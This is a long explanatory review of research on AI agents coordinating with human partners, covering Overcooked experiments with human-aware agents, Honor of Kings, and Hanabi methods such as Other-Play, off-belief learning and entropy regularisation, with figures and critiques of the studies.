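Communicating well added between 10 and 14 points in every column. If the games were split evenly between the agents, the figures for teams with one person rest on about 100 games each, so a single gap of this size could be chance, but four in the same direction are less likely to be. Because the agents barely differed in playing ability, the gaps measure fairly directly how much coordination with people helps. They suggest that the strong agents that didn't communicate had been losing games they could have won. Agents that carried out commands at random did worse than those that ignored them.

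In a second study, *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 players what they wanted from a game, and a high personal score got more votes than winning. The researchers then gave Wukong further training with a human proxy, rewarding it when the proxy achieved more of its personal goals than it had with the ordinary Wukong. That baseline was important because a simpler version, rewarded for everything the proxy achieved, followed the proxy around for the whole game, and its team's win rate fell sharply.

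With top-1% players, the ordinary Wukong won 52% of games and the helpful version 46.7%. With top-30% players, the figures were 34% and 30%. If the games were split evenly, each figure comes from about 150 games, too few to be sure of such small differences, although simulated games also showed a slightly lower win rate for the helpful version. The players' personal results were clearly better with the helpful agent, and they preferred it overall, though high ratings from teammates don't prove that a team wins more. In one recorded case, Wukong competed with its teammate for a monster that yields resources, while the helpful agent left the monster to the person, a difference that win rates would not reveal.

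### When strength is enough

Whether a strong agent can win with a weaker partner depends partly on their opponents. In the chess experiment, Leela and Maia scored 92.5% against two Maias, even though Leela was a worse partner for Maia than any of the three engines built for that role. Comparing mixed pairs with human pairs in Capture the Flag also matches one strong and one weak player against two weak ones. An agent can win such a match easily while wasting much of what its partner could contribute. Its team only starts to lose games because of this waste when the opponents also have a strong player, as they did in the other chess matches and in *Honor of Kings*.

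How well an agent does with human teammates also depends on how much one player can do alone. In Capture the Flag, a fast runner can steal a flag and bring it home while a teammate wanders around. In tag-team chess, the partner makes about half of the team's moves, so a strong position is worth little if the partner can't find the next good move.

Poor teamwork is harder to hide in Overcooked. There is no opposing team to outplay, so every delay lowers the score, and in the Forced Coordination kitchen even a highly skilled cook can't make up for an idle partner.

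## What did the first Overcooked experiment with people find?

Robotics researchers had long designed machines on the assumption that people make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, but knew of no earlier work on what happens when agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, assume their human partners play optimally. They predicted that agents trained to play well with other agents would do much worse with people, and that using human data in training would help significantly. They tested both predictions first with models of people and then with 60 real people.

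### The kitchens and the recordings

Two cooks can lose time by getting in each other's way or by dividing the work badly, and the importance of each problem varies across the five kitchens. Movement is the main difficulty in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Strouse and colleagues point out that in Coordination Ring, the cooks can do equally well by both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise.

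In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, each cook has a separate room, so they can't collide and the hard part is dividing the work. In Asymmetric Advantages, though, a cook can make and deliver soup alone. Counter Circuit is hard in both ways because the cooks can block each other, and passing onions over the counter only saves time if the partner picks them up.

To learn how people play in these kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and recorded pairs of them in games of about 1,200 steps. They dropped games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. That left 15 to 17 games for every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which had 12. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which reused the recordings, reports that a game took less than three minutes,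 so the researchers had under an hour of play for each kitchen.

The training model was cloned from a random half of each kitchen's games and served as a practice partner for agents. The test model was cloned from the other half and took the person's place in the tests. Each model was therefore trained on about eight games, or six in Forced Coordination.

With so little data, a network would struggle to learn from the full picture of the kitchen, so Carroll and colleagues gave the cloned models a hand-made summary of 64 numbers, such as the distance and direction to the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest pot with two onions in it. The models still got stuck at times, for instance by walking into each other, so the researchers made a model take a random action after it had been stuck in the same position for three steps.

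The researchers trained five versions of each imitation model and chose one pair by hand, looking for a test model that scored slightly higher than the training model. This was meant to be realistic, since imitations usually play worse than the people they imitate. In the first three kitchens, most of the models scored about as well with their own copies as an average person did with another person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the models did much worse, which affected the later results.

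### The agents

Carroll and colleagues compared five main types of agent:

- Self-play agents came from five separate runs per kitchen.
- PBT agents trained in populations of just three, and every possible pair practised together in each round.
- A joint planner, which did no learning, worked out the best plan for both cooks, took its own first step, looked at what its partner had done and then planned again for both.
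- An imitation agent was simply the training model in the agent's seat.
- A human-aware agent used reinforcement learning to find a good response to the training model.

The human-aware agent often never learned to cook properly when it practised with the cloned partner from the start, because that partner was good enough to earn points alone. So in four of the kitchens, the researchers began with self-play and gradually shifted to practice with the cloned partner. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing.

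The joint planner looked three deliveries ahead and chose among larger actions such as "get an onion", using a precomputed list of the quickest routes. It needed so much computation that the researchers could use it in only two kitchens. In those two kitchens, they also tested a human-aware planner, which chose its best actions assuming that its partner would act as the training model predicted.

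### How much of the loss comes from the partner?

Some of a self-play agent's drop with the test model is unavoidable, because the test model is a slower cook. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues used what they called the gold standard, the score of their extra agent trained directly with the test model. In the notation from earlier, with $A$ for the self-play agent, $P$ for the test model and $G$ for the agent trained with it, the drop splits into two parts:

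$$S(A,A) - S(A,P) = \big[S(A,A) - S(G,P)\big] + \big[S(G,P) - S(A,P)\big]$$

The first bracket is what even a well-prepared agent loses by having this partner. The second is what agent $A$ loses because it wasn't prepared for the partner. If human error explained the whole loss, the second bracket would be about zero. Its measured value could be too low but not too high, because training may not have found the best response to the test model.

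In 400-step games, self-play agents paired with their own copies scored substantially higher than the gold standard, so the test model's weakness as a partner did lower scores. But when paired with the test model, self-play and PBT agents fell far below the gold standard and struggled to match even the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did better than either of them, but it also fell short of the gold standard because it had learned to work with the training model, which doesn't play exactly like the test model.

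The original results are bar charts without printed values. For actual numbers, Moreira-Kanaley (2022), in *Smart Team Play*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is more useful. It reports a rerun in two kitchens with the original settings and three training runs, and gives these average scores:

| Pair | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play agent and test model | 68 | 57 |
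| PBT agent and test model | 70 | 110 |
| Imitation agent and test model | 127 | 59 |
| Human-aware agent and test model | 129 | 127 |
| PBT agent and PBT agent | 200 | 207 |

Two PBT agents delivered about ten soups in a game, while a self-play agent paired with the test model delivered about three. The human-aware agent's scores also set a lower bound on the gold standard. In Coordination Ring, this agent scored 127 points with the test model, even though it had never practised with it. The self-play agent scored 57 with the same partner, so at least 70 points of its loss came from how it played rather than from its partner's failings.

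The imitation agent did almost as well as the human-aware agent in Asymmetric Advantages but no better than the self-play agent in Coordination Ring. One plausible reason is that the cooks can't collide in Asymmetric Advantages, so an agent only needs to cook reasonably well and have human habits. In Coordination Ring, one cook has to give way to the other, and the imitation agents tended to walk into each other.

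*Cooperative AI for Overcooked* (Nestorov, 2023), a later Delft thesis, repeated the experiment in the same two kitchens. PBT agents scored 65 and 70 with the test model, compared with 180 and 170 with each other, and human-aware agents scored 119 and 143. The figures for self-play and imitation are identical to Moreira-Kanaley's, so they probably aren't new measurements. The agents that Nestorov did retrain rank in the same order as before, but PBT's score in Coordination Ring was 110 in the earlier thesis and 70 in this one, so exact values from three or four runs aren't very reliable. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* also tested agents with a cloned human in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and the human-aware agent beat both self-play and imitation in all three.

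### The planners

The joint planner scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did when paired with copies of themselves. With the test model, its score dropped far below the gold standard. Carroll and colleagues attributed much of this drop to speed, since the planner assumed its partner would move optimally and people move much more slowly.

A planner that knew exactly what the test model would do performed well, but the human-aware planner, which had the training model's predictions instead, did far worse. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers made every player in these tests always choose its most likely action. If two such players return to a situation they have already been in, they do what they did before, and can repeat the same actions for the rest of the game. A small error in the human model was therefore enough to stop the cooking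 altogether.

The planners' scores are rougher than the others because the researchers ran the planners for 100 steps and multiplied the results by four. Still, knowledge of how people play helped the learning agent a good deal, but helped the planner only when it was exact.

### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, PBT or human-aware. Pairs with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other pairings in the remaining two. In some cases, a person paired with the human-aware agent scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

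Across all kitchens, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-aware agent scored higher than self-play (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01) in pairwise comparisons corrected for the number of tests. The 224 in the first result indicates that the analysis counted games rather than people, although each person played up to five. Games by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest.

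The result also depends on which games are counted. Many participants hardly tried to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they knew it was an AI and wanted to see what would break it. Carroll and colleagues looked through the recordings and removed these games and some broken ones, which came to 15 with PBT agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with human-aware agents. Because the numbers are similar, the cuts are unlikely to have favoured one type by much. When the uncooperative games were included, the human-aware agents' lead over PBT stayed significant, but their lead over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The overall effect shrank to F(2, 250) = 4.10. The paper gives p < .01 for this too, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018.

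Referees raised two further doubts in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper. One noticed that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens, so the overall result doesn't establish a difference in each one. Another pointed out that people seemed to have played the kitchens in a fixed order. The user study kept that order for every type of agent, which makes the comparison between agents fair. But people had more practice by the later kitchens, so comparisons between kitchens are less reliable.

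The human-aware agent's lead doesn't seem to come from being a better cook in general. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used browser versions of the PBT and human-aware agents as test partners for newer agents, and reports how many dishes they delivered per game with their own copies and with each other:

| Kitchen | Two PBT agents | Two human-aware agents | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
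| Cramped Room | 4.93 | 4.83 | 3.75 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4.33 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| Coordination Ring | 3.04 | 2.81 | 2.29 |
| Forced Coordination | 4.30 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| Counter Circuit | 3.99 | 2.20 | 1.17 |

Two PBT agents outscored two human-aware agents in every kitchen, yet people scored more with the human-aware agent. The human-aware pair's low scores may understate each agent's skill, since each learned to play with an imitation of a person and not with another agent like itself. But if greater skill explained the human-aware agent's better results with people, one would expect two of them to win in at least one kitchen in this table.

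### Why people narrowed the gap

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the test model, partly because the simulation favored the agent. The training and test models came from the same batch of recordings and used the same 64 numbers and the same rule for getting unstuck. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the training model was very likely more like the test model than like a real person.

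They also guess that people, who unlike the test model learn during a game, made up for some of the other agents' faults. That helps a self-play agent more than a human-aware one, which people have to work around less. The two experiments also used slightly different agents, which may have affected the results. After the user study, the researchers improved the training settings and reran the simulations, but they didn't repeat the study with people.

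Carroll and colleagues attribute the differences between kitchens to the quality of the training and of the human model. Where both were good, as in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the human-aware agent beat self-play, PBT and pairs of people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the cloned models imitated people poorly, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behavior.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the result depended on which room the agent started in. It did very well from one room, but its training for the other had gone badly, and there it left most of the hard work to its partner. In one of the two simulated arrangements, an agent paired with the test model outscored a pair of agents. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that the test model's job was hard to learn by reinforcement learning. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a newer self-play agent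 paired with its own copy delivered 7.84 dishes in that kitchen, against 4.33 for the PBT agents from 2019, so some of the agents in the original comparison were not yet very good at the game.

To check what each agent in effect expected from its partner, Carroll and colleagues measured how well the models predicted people's actions in the user study. They scored each prediction as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given to what the person did, so lower scores are better. Spreading the probability evenly over the six possible actions gives a score of about 1.79 per step. A confident wrong guess scores much higher, up to a limit of 6.9 that the researchers set to keep the numbers manageable. The limit mostly helped the self-play and PBT agents, which were most often confident and wrong, but they still predicted poorly. The cloned models did much better. *The Boltzmann Policy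 Distribution* reports a similar result for recorded games between people, in which a self-play agent predicted the next action no better than chance in any of three kitchens. An agent that treats its partner as a copy of itself therefore predicts a human partner's actions very poorly.

### What went wrong in the kitchens

The self-play agents had become very specialized. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, they used only the top pot, while people used both. When a person chose to fill the bottom pot, the agent would stand by the top one and wait for the person to deliver the soup from it. The human-aware agent learned to use either pot as needed.

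In Coordination Ring, self-play and PBT agents usually acted as if all traffic would go one way during a given part of the job. When a person came from the other direction, the two collided, and the agent kept pushing forward until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. When it carried onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to whichever way the person was going, but when it carried a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was standing in it.

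Carroll and colleagues say that people had no preferred direction, but later evidence suggests that people may be less evenly divided over how to play this kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes 25 people playing in Coordination Ring with an agent that had learned eight conventions. At moments when one convention clearly fitted a player's behaviour, 20 of the 25 players most often matched the one that plain self-play had found. These conventions may involve more than direction, and the agent's behaviour could have influenced the players. Nobody followed any convention perfectly, so even an agent that had learned the most popular one would have met many unfamiliar moves.

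The failures in Cramped Room were milder. After picking up a soup, self-play and PBT agents always took the same route to the serving counter, right and then down, even when a person was blocking the corner and a small detour would have worked. People noticed and learned to keep out of the way. The human-aware agent couldn't learn to take advantage of such adjustments, because its practice partner had never made any.

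Carroll and colleagues present all this as speculation from watching games, and they didn't count how often each failure occurred. Conventions explain the failures with the pot and the ring well. The agent's failure to take a detour seems more likely to have happened because it had never needed one in self-play, where its copy never blocked the way.

### Small models, separate kitchens and a rival explanation

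Eight games are not much to learn human behaviour from. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the cloned models' play with the original recordings in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and found that the models didn't cover everything people did. So an agent can do well with the test model and still be unprepared for many real players. The crudeness of the models was part of Carroll and colleagues' argument that if even a naive human model helped, better ones would help more.

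That argument has limits, because a poor human model can also do harm. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns points with the practice partner, including exploiting quirks that no person has. It can also lead the partner into situations missing from the recordings, where the partner's behaviour is a poor guide to what a person would do. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained cloned models and agents to work across many kitchens. With ordinary cloning, the human-aware agents did even worse than self-play agents when they played with simulated humans, though starting the cloned model from a trained self-play agent fixed this. In the 2019 experiment, each agent and each human model had to handle only one kitchen. This made the modelling easier, so the success of simple cloning there may not carry over to an agent that has to cook in any kitchen.

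Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for their results. The training model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. That variety alone might explain the benefit, whether or not the training partner resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because PBT, which is supposed to make agents more robust, had the same problem as self-play, and so did the joint planner, which can work out a plan from any situation.

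The first observation is weak evidence, since three agents that learn together may not provide much variety. The planner's results are better evidence. No situation is unfamiliar to it, so its losses with the test model must come largely from wrong assumptions about its partner. These results count against the rival explanation of why agents fail, but they don't show that learning from human recordings solves the problem, because the planner that relied on the training model did badly.

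The published paper has no comparison with an agent that practised with a partner as erratic as the training model but not based on people. One NeurIPS referee thanked the researchers for an extra experiment with a "noisy optimality condition", which sounds similar, but the paper doesn't report it. The scores in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* offer some indirect evidence. If practice with the training model had made the human-aware agent more robust in general, it should also have coped better with unfamiliar AI partners. With a PBT partner it delivered 3.75 dishes in Cramped Room and 2.29 in Coordination Ring, while a newer self-play agent delivered 4.36 and 2.70 with the same partner. These are two of the kitchens where the human-aware agent did best with people, so its advantage there may well have been specific to people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, however,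 it clearly beat the self-play agent with the PBT partner (1.44 against 0.21, and 1.17 against 0.33), as general robustness would predict. The self-play agent also came from different training code, so these differences can't settle whether the human-aware agent's advantage was specific to people.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) reported that training in a wider range of situations stopped separately trained self-play agents from failing completely when paired in Forced Coordination. Carroll and colleagues had wanted to try training a single agent to play in any kitchen. Such an agent couldn't rely on habits that suit one floor plan, and it might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use.

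## Why do agents in Hanabi invent signals that people cannot read?

In Overcooked, people could often see what an agent was doing wrong and work around it, for instance by keeping clear of the corner it always used. People have less information in Hanabi, because an agent's conventions are about what a hint means, and its partner sees only the hint.

### How people read hints

People don't take hints literally either. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) replayed 425 two-player games between people from the website hanab.live. For each card played, it calculated the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The average was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. For cards that no hint had pointed to, the average was 68.5%, and 22.3% failed. Regular players on that site share a published set of conventions,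 so casual players probably read less into a hint.

Still, a newcomer could reconstruct the reasoning behind some of these conventions. Bard and colleagues describe a move called the finesse, which needs at least three players. Suppose the white stack stands at 1 and the red stack is empty. Anna tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Carl will assume it is the white 2 and play it. Ben, who plays before Carl, sees this and wonders why Anna would cause a mistake. The only good explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and should play it now. He can work this out just by assuming that Anna wants to help.

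### How a private code develops

Self-play agents develop signals for "play your newest card" too, but a person has no way to work them out. In this invented example, the white stack is at 2, red and green are at 1, and blue and yellow are empty. The receiver holds, from oldest to newest, a green 4, a red 4, a blue 2, a yellow 5 and a white 3. Only the white 3 is playable.

If hints carry only their literal meaning, the receiver needs two of them, "white" and "3", to be sure that its newest card, a white 3, is safe to play. Suppose instead that the two agents share a code in which "red" or "yellow" means that the newest card is playable. The sender says "red", which literally points to the receiver's red 4. The receiver plays the white 3, and the team saves a hint token. Having two colours for the same message is useful because players may only name a colour that their partner holds. A five-card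 hand from a full deck contains a red card 69% of the time, and a red or yellow card 93% of the time.

A person receiving the hint "red" would probably take it to mean that the red card is playable. The person would then play the red 4, and the team would lose a life because the red stack needs a 2. Likewise, when a person says "red" to point out a playable red 2, the agent plays its newest card, whatever that is.

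Nobody programs a code like this. It can grow out of an accident in training. Let $q$ be the probability that the receiver's newest card is playable. Let $a$ be the probability that the sender says "red" or "yellow" when it is, and $b$ the probability that the sender says so when it isn't. After such a hint, the probability that the newest card is playable is

$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

Suppose the newest card is playable with probability $q$ = 30%, and the sender hints "red" or "yellow" with probability $a$ when it is playable and $b$ when it isn't. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the choice of hint reveals nothing about whether the card is playable, and the probability stays at 30%. But an untrained network has small accidental preferences. If $a$ happens to be 35% and $b$ 25%, the probability rises to 37.5% after one of these hints. Playing the newest card now scores slightly better after "red"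 or "yellow" than after other hints, so training makes that response more common. The sender then scores better by giving these hints more often when the newest card is playable and less often when it isn't. So $a$ rises and $b$ falls, which makes the receiver's response score better still. By the time $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 5%, the newest card is playable after 89% of these hints.

The choice of red and yellow is arbitrary. Blue would have worked just as well, and another run with different starting parameters may well use it. The self-play score $S(A, A)$ doesn't penalize an odd code, because the only partner that has to decode it is a copy with the same parameters. The score even favours codes over plain hints, because codes save tokens.

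### Codes in the first learning agents

Bard and colleagues found that after a hint about any colour, one of their agents discarded its fourth card about 40% of the time, though that discard made up only 10% of its moves overall. Another agent, from a separate run of the same method, used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

The researchers then paired the ten best agents from separate training runs with each other. Each agent scored 20 or more when playing with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply when the agents played with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy. Under the official scoring, a pair that loses all three lives gets zero, so these pairs were losing all their lives in nearly every game.

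A second type of agent, called Rainbow, learned nearly the same conventions in every run. It mostly gave number hints, which typically meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues guess that Rainbow had few conventions to choose from because it remembered only the last move. So agents from separate runs can agree on a signal even if it isn't natural for people.

The best-known figures come from SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. During training, each SAD agent sees both the partly random move its partner made and the move its partner's policy rated highest, so random exploration doesn't obscure the signals. Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other, or 3.02 if the worst agent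 is excluded. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner responded by playing its second card.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that found the odd lever in the lever game, makes codes based on arbitrary labels useless during training. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, and let $\phi(A)$ be the policy that plays like $A$ but with the labels swapped. Self-play maximizes $S(A, A)$. Other-Play looks for

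$$A^* = \arg\max_A \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[S(A, \phi(A))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is drawn at random from all the relabellings supplied to the program. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Training works like this:

1. Before each game, the program picks a random recolouring for each player separately.
2. Each player sees the cards, stacks and hints in its own colours. The program translates its moves back into the real game.
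3. The agent learns from the shared score as it would in self-play.

When the sender in the example says "red", the receiver is equally likely to see any of the five colours. It sees red or yellow 40% of the time whether or not its newest card is playable, so using the code doesn't improve the score. The hint still conveys its literal information, because it points to the same cards and the colours of the receiver's stacks have changed in the same way.

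Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Without Other-Play, an extra training task raised it to 17.65. In this task, the network predicts whether each card is playable, discardable or not certain to be either. With both additions, the agents averaged 24.06 with their own copies and 22.07 in cross-play, or 22.49 excluding the worst agent. The prediction task therefore accounts for a good deal of the high score usually attributed to Other-Play.

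Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and knowing nothing about either. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but with a different person for each deck. The average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = 0.004).

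These averages count the cards played before the team lost its last life. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, and all of those games would score zero under the official rules. The self-play agent also came from an earlier project, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference. Despite the Other-Play agent's better score, people in Siu and colleagues' later study preferred a rule-based agent as a teammate.

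Agents trained with recolouring can still invent many private codes. Other-Play doesn't shuffle the numbers, because they aren't interchangeable (a 1 has to be played before a 2), so a hint of "3" can still mean "discard your oldest card". Agents can also use a code that treats all colours alike, as one of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents did when it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

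### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how the receiver interprets signals. An off-belief agent interprets every past move as if a fixed, agreed player $\pi_0$ had made it, while expecting all future moves to come from the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$. In the simplest version, $\pi_0$ moves at random.

Write $h$ for everything the agent has seen and $s$ for the full state of the game, including the agent's own hidden cards. The agent first works out how likely each state would be if $\pi_0$ had made all the past moves:

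$$B_{\pi_0}(s \mid h) = P(s \mid h, \pi_0)$$

It then values each possible action $a$ by its immediate reward plus the rewards to come if both players follow $\pi_1$ from the next state $s'$:

$$Q(a \mid h) = \sum_s B_{\pi_0}(s \mid h)\,\Big(R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_1}(s')\big]\Big)$$

Finally, it favours the actions with higher values:

$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{Q(a \mid h)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a' \mid h)/T}}$$

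The smaller the temperature $T$, the more consistently the agent takes the best action.

In the example hand, a random player would have been about as likely to say "red" whether or not the newest card was playable. The receiver therefore keeps its estimate at 30% and has no reason to play the card, so no private code develops from the accident. Literal hints are still useful, because a card that a random player calls white is still white, and the sender can count on its partner to use that fact.

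A toy game from the same paper shows the effect of the split between past and future. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents used the light, but it meant "cat" in about half of the training runs and "dog" in the rest, so pairs from different runs scored either 10 or −10. Agents trained to play well with a random partner ended the game, because a random Bob guesses badly even when he can see the animal. Off-belief agents showed Bob the animal and scored 5 with every partner.

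Each combination of $\pi_0$ and temperature gives exactly one solution. At the last move, the values depend only on the rules and on beliefs that $\pi_0$ has already fixed. Those values determine the policy at that move, which determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. This argument requires players to take turns. A game with simultaneous moves, like Overcooked, first needs an artificial order of moves, and the choice of order can change the result.

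Training can also be repeated in levels. From level 2 up, each agent interprets past moves as if the agent one level below had made them. The level 1 agent tends to hint at useful cards, so the level 2 agent can infer that a card is useful when its partner hints at it.

Hu and colleagues tested the levels with separately trained copies and with a bot cloned from people's games on a website:

| Agent | With itself | Cross-play | With cloned human play |
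| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without any conventions, so private codes add only about three points for a pair that shares them. It scores slightly lower than Other-Play in cross-play but five points higher when paired with the cloned bot.

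Fukushima and colleagues applied their measure to these agents too. At level 1, plays failed 1.6 percentage points less often than the literal content predicted. The gap grew with every level and reached 21.7 points at level 5, close to the 26.2 points for pairs of people. This indicates that the agents' choices of move convey more than their literal content, as people's seem to. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how much more, and similar gaps don't mean that agents and people infer the same things from a hint.

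### Entropy regularisation

Other-Play needs the programmer to supply the relabellings, and off-belief learning needs a model of the hidden cards and a new round of training for each level. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) got higher cross-play scores than either method by increasing entropy regularization, a setting that ordinary training already has.

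Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$H(A \mid h) = -\sum_a A(a \mid h)\,\ln A(a \mid h)$$

A policy's entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds this entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the learning signal at every decision. Programmers normally use a small coefficient to keep an agent exploring.

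Forkel and colleagues explain the effect of a large entropy bonus with a small game in which two players each pick one of three options. They earn 2 if both pick the first or both pick the second, −2 if one picks the first and the other the second, and 1 if either picks the third. Self-play settles on the first or second option, so agents from separate runs average zero when paired. When the bonus's weight, $\alpha$, is large enough, the players can't favor either risky option strongly enough to settle on it, and the only stable outcome is to pick the two equally often. At the threshold, an $\alpha$ of about 1.1, each player picks the third option 45% of the time and each of the others 27%, for an average of only 0.7. But after training, the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, which is the third option, so every pair earns 1.

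The same thing can happen to a code in Hanabi. A partner that makes many random moves will sometimes say "red" when the newest card isn't playable, which raises $b$ and makes the signal less reliable. The literal information that the card is red is still true, however random the partner's moves are.

In two-player Hanabi, an agent trained with independent PPO, an off-the-shelf learning method, and a coefficient of 0.01 scored 24.51 points with its own copy and 15.45 in cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.05, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45, so the agent became more compatible with almost no loss in its score with its own copy. In the three-player game, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

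The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results. Forkel and colleagues proved that above some finite coefficient, training always ends at the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes exact, infinitely small training steps and a separate parameter for every action in every situation. An earlier version of the paper also covered ordinary, noisy steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

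A large coefficient can also prevent good play. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal carries an 8-point penalty, the best policy that doesn't rely on a code earns 2 points, but only if Bob hardly ever guesses wrong after seeing the animal. When the coefficient is above the threshold, Bob makes too many random moves, so Alice ends the game for 1 point instead. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

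### High cross-play scores, low scores with people's conventions

The self-play agent tested with 20 people was early evidence that an agent can play well with other agents but poorly with people. Hu and colleagues report that it averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, far above the 2.52 average of the more varied SAD group. With people, it averaged only 9.15.

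In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published a larger comparison that paired existing Hanabi agents with two kinds of stand-ins for people. The first kind was a pair of bots trained on records of human games. The second was the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the beginner-level written conventions of a group of players called H-Group.

| Agent | With itself | Inter-seed cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
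| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy raised cross-play scores by almost nine points, but there was no similar gain with the human-trained bots. Scores with those bots fell from 13.60 to 11.64, though this drop may be due to chance because the runs with ordinary entropy varied a lot.

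The high-entropy agents almost certainly use conventions, because they score over 24 together, while level 1 off-belief agents, which use none, score about 21. Strong regularisation seems to bring every run to the same conventions. The runs share a learning method and a set of rules, which can be enough for them to agree with each other, but neither pulls them towards the conventions that people happen to use.

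Off-belief learning builds conventions one step at a time from the literal content of hints, on the assumption that a partner mentions a card for a good reason. People make the same assumption, which probably explains why the level 4 agents scored 19.70 with the human-trained bots. It is less clear why the level 6 agents scored only 14.92. The extra levels may add inferences that people don't make. But the level 6 agents also came from a different implementation with a different learning algorithm, and in the 2021 experiments the score with cloned human play rose slightly at every level. Testing levels 4 and 6 of the same implementation would help separate the two explanations.

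All four agents did badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, which averages 21.05 when it plays with copies of itself. Under H-Group's rules, each hint is about one particular card and signals what to do with it. If the hint touches the player's oldest previously unhinted card, it is about that card and often means "don't discard this". Otherwise, it is about the leftmost newly hinted card and normally means "play this". In the example hand, a bot following these rules would take "red" as an instruction to play the red 4, just as a person might.

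Discards cause trouble too. Under the same rules, a player with nothing better to do discards the oldest unhinted card, so the partner watches that card and uses a hint to save it if it is valuable. An agent that discards a different card can throw away an important one that the bot had no reason to protect.

The agents might do better with other partners than these low scores suggest. Nobody had given them H-Group's rules, and a person who had never read those rules would also make mistakes with this bot. The human-trained bots learned from records of many players' games, so they may cope better with a partner who has other habits.

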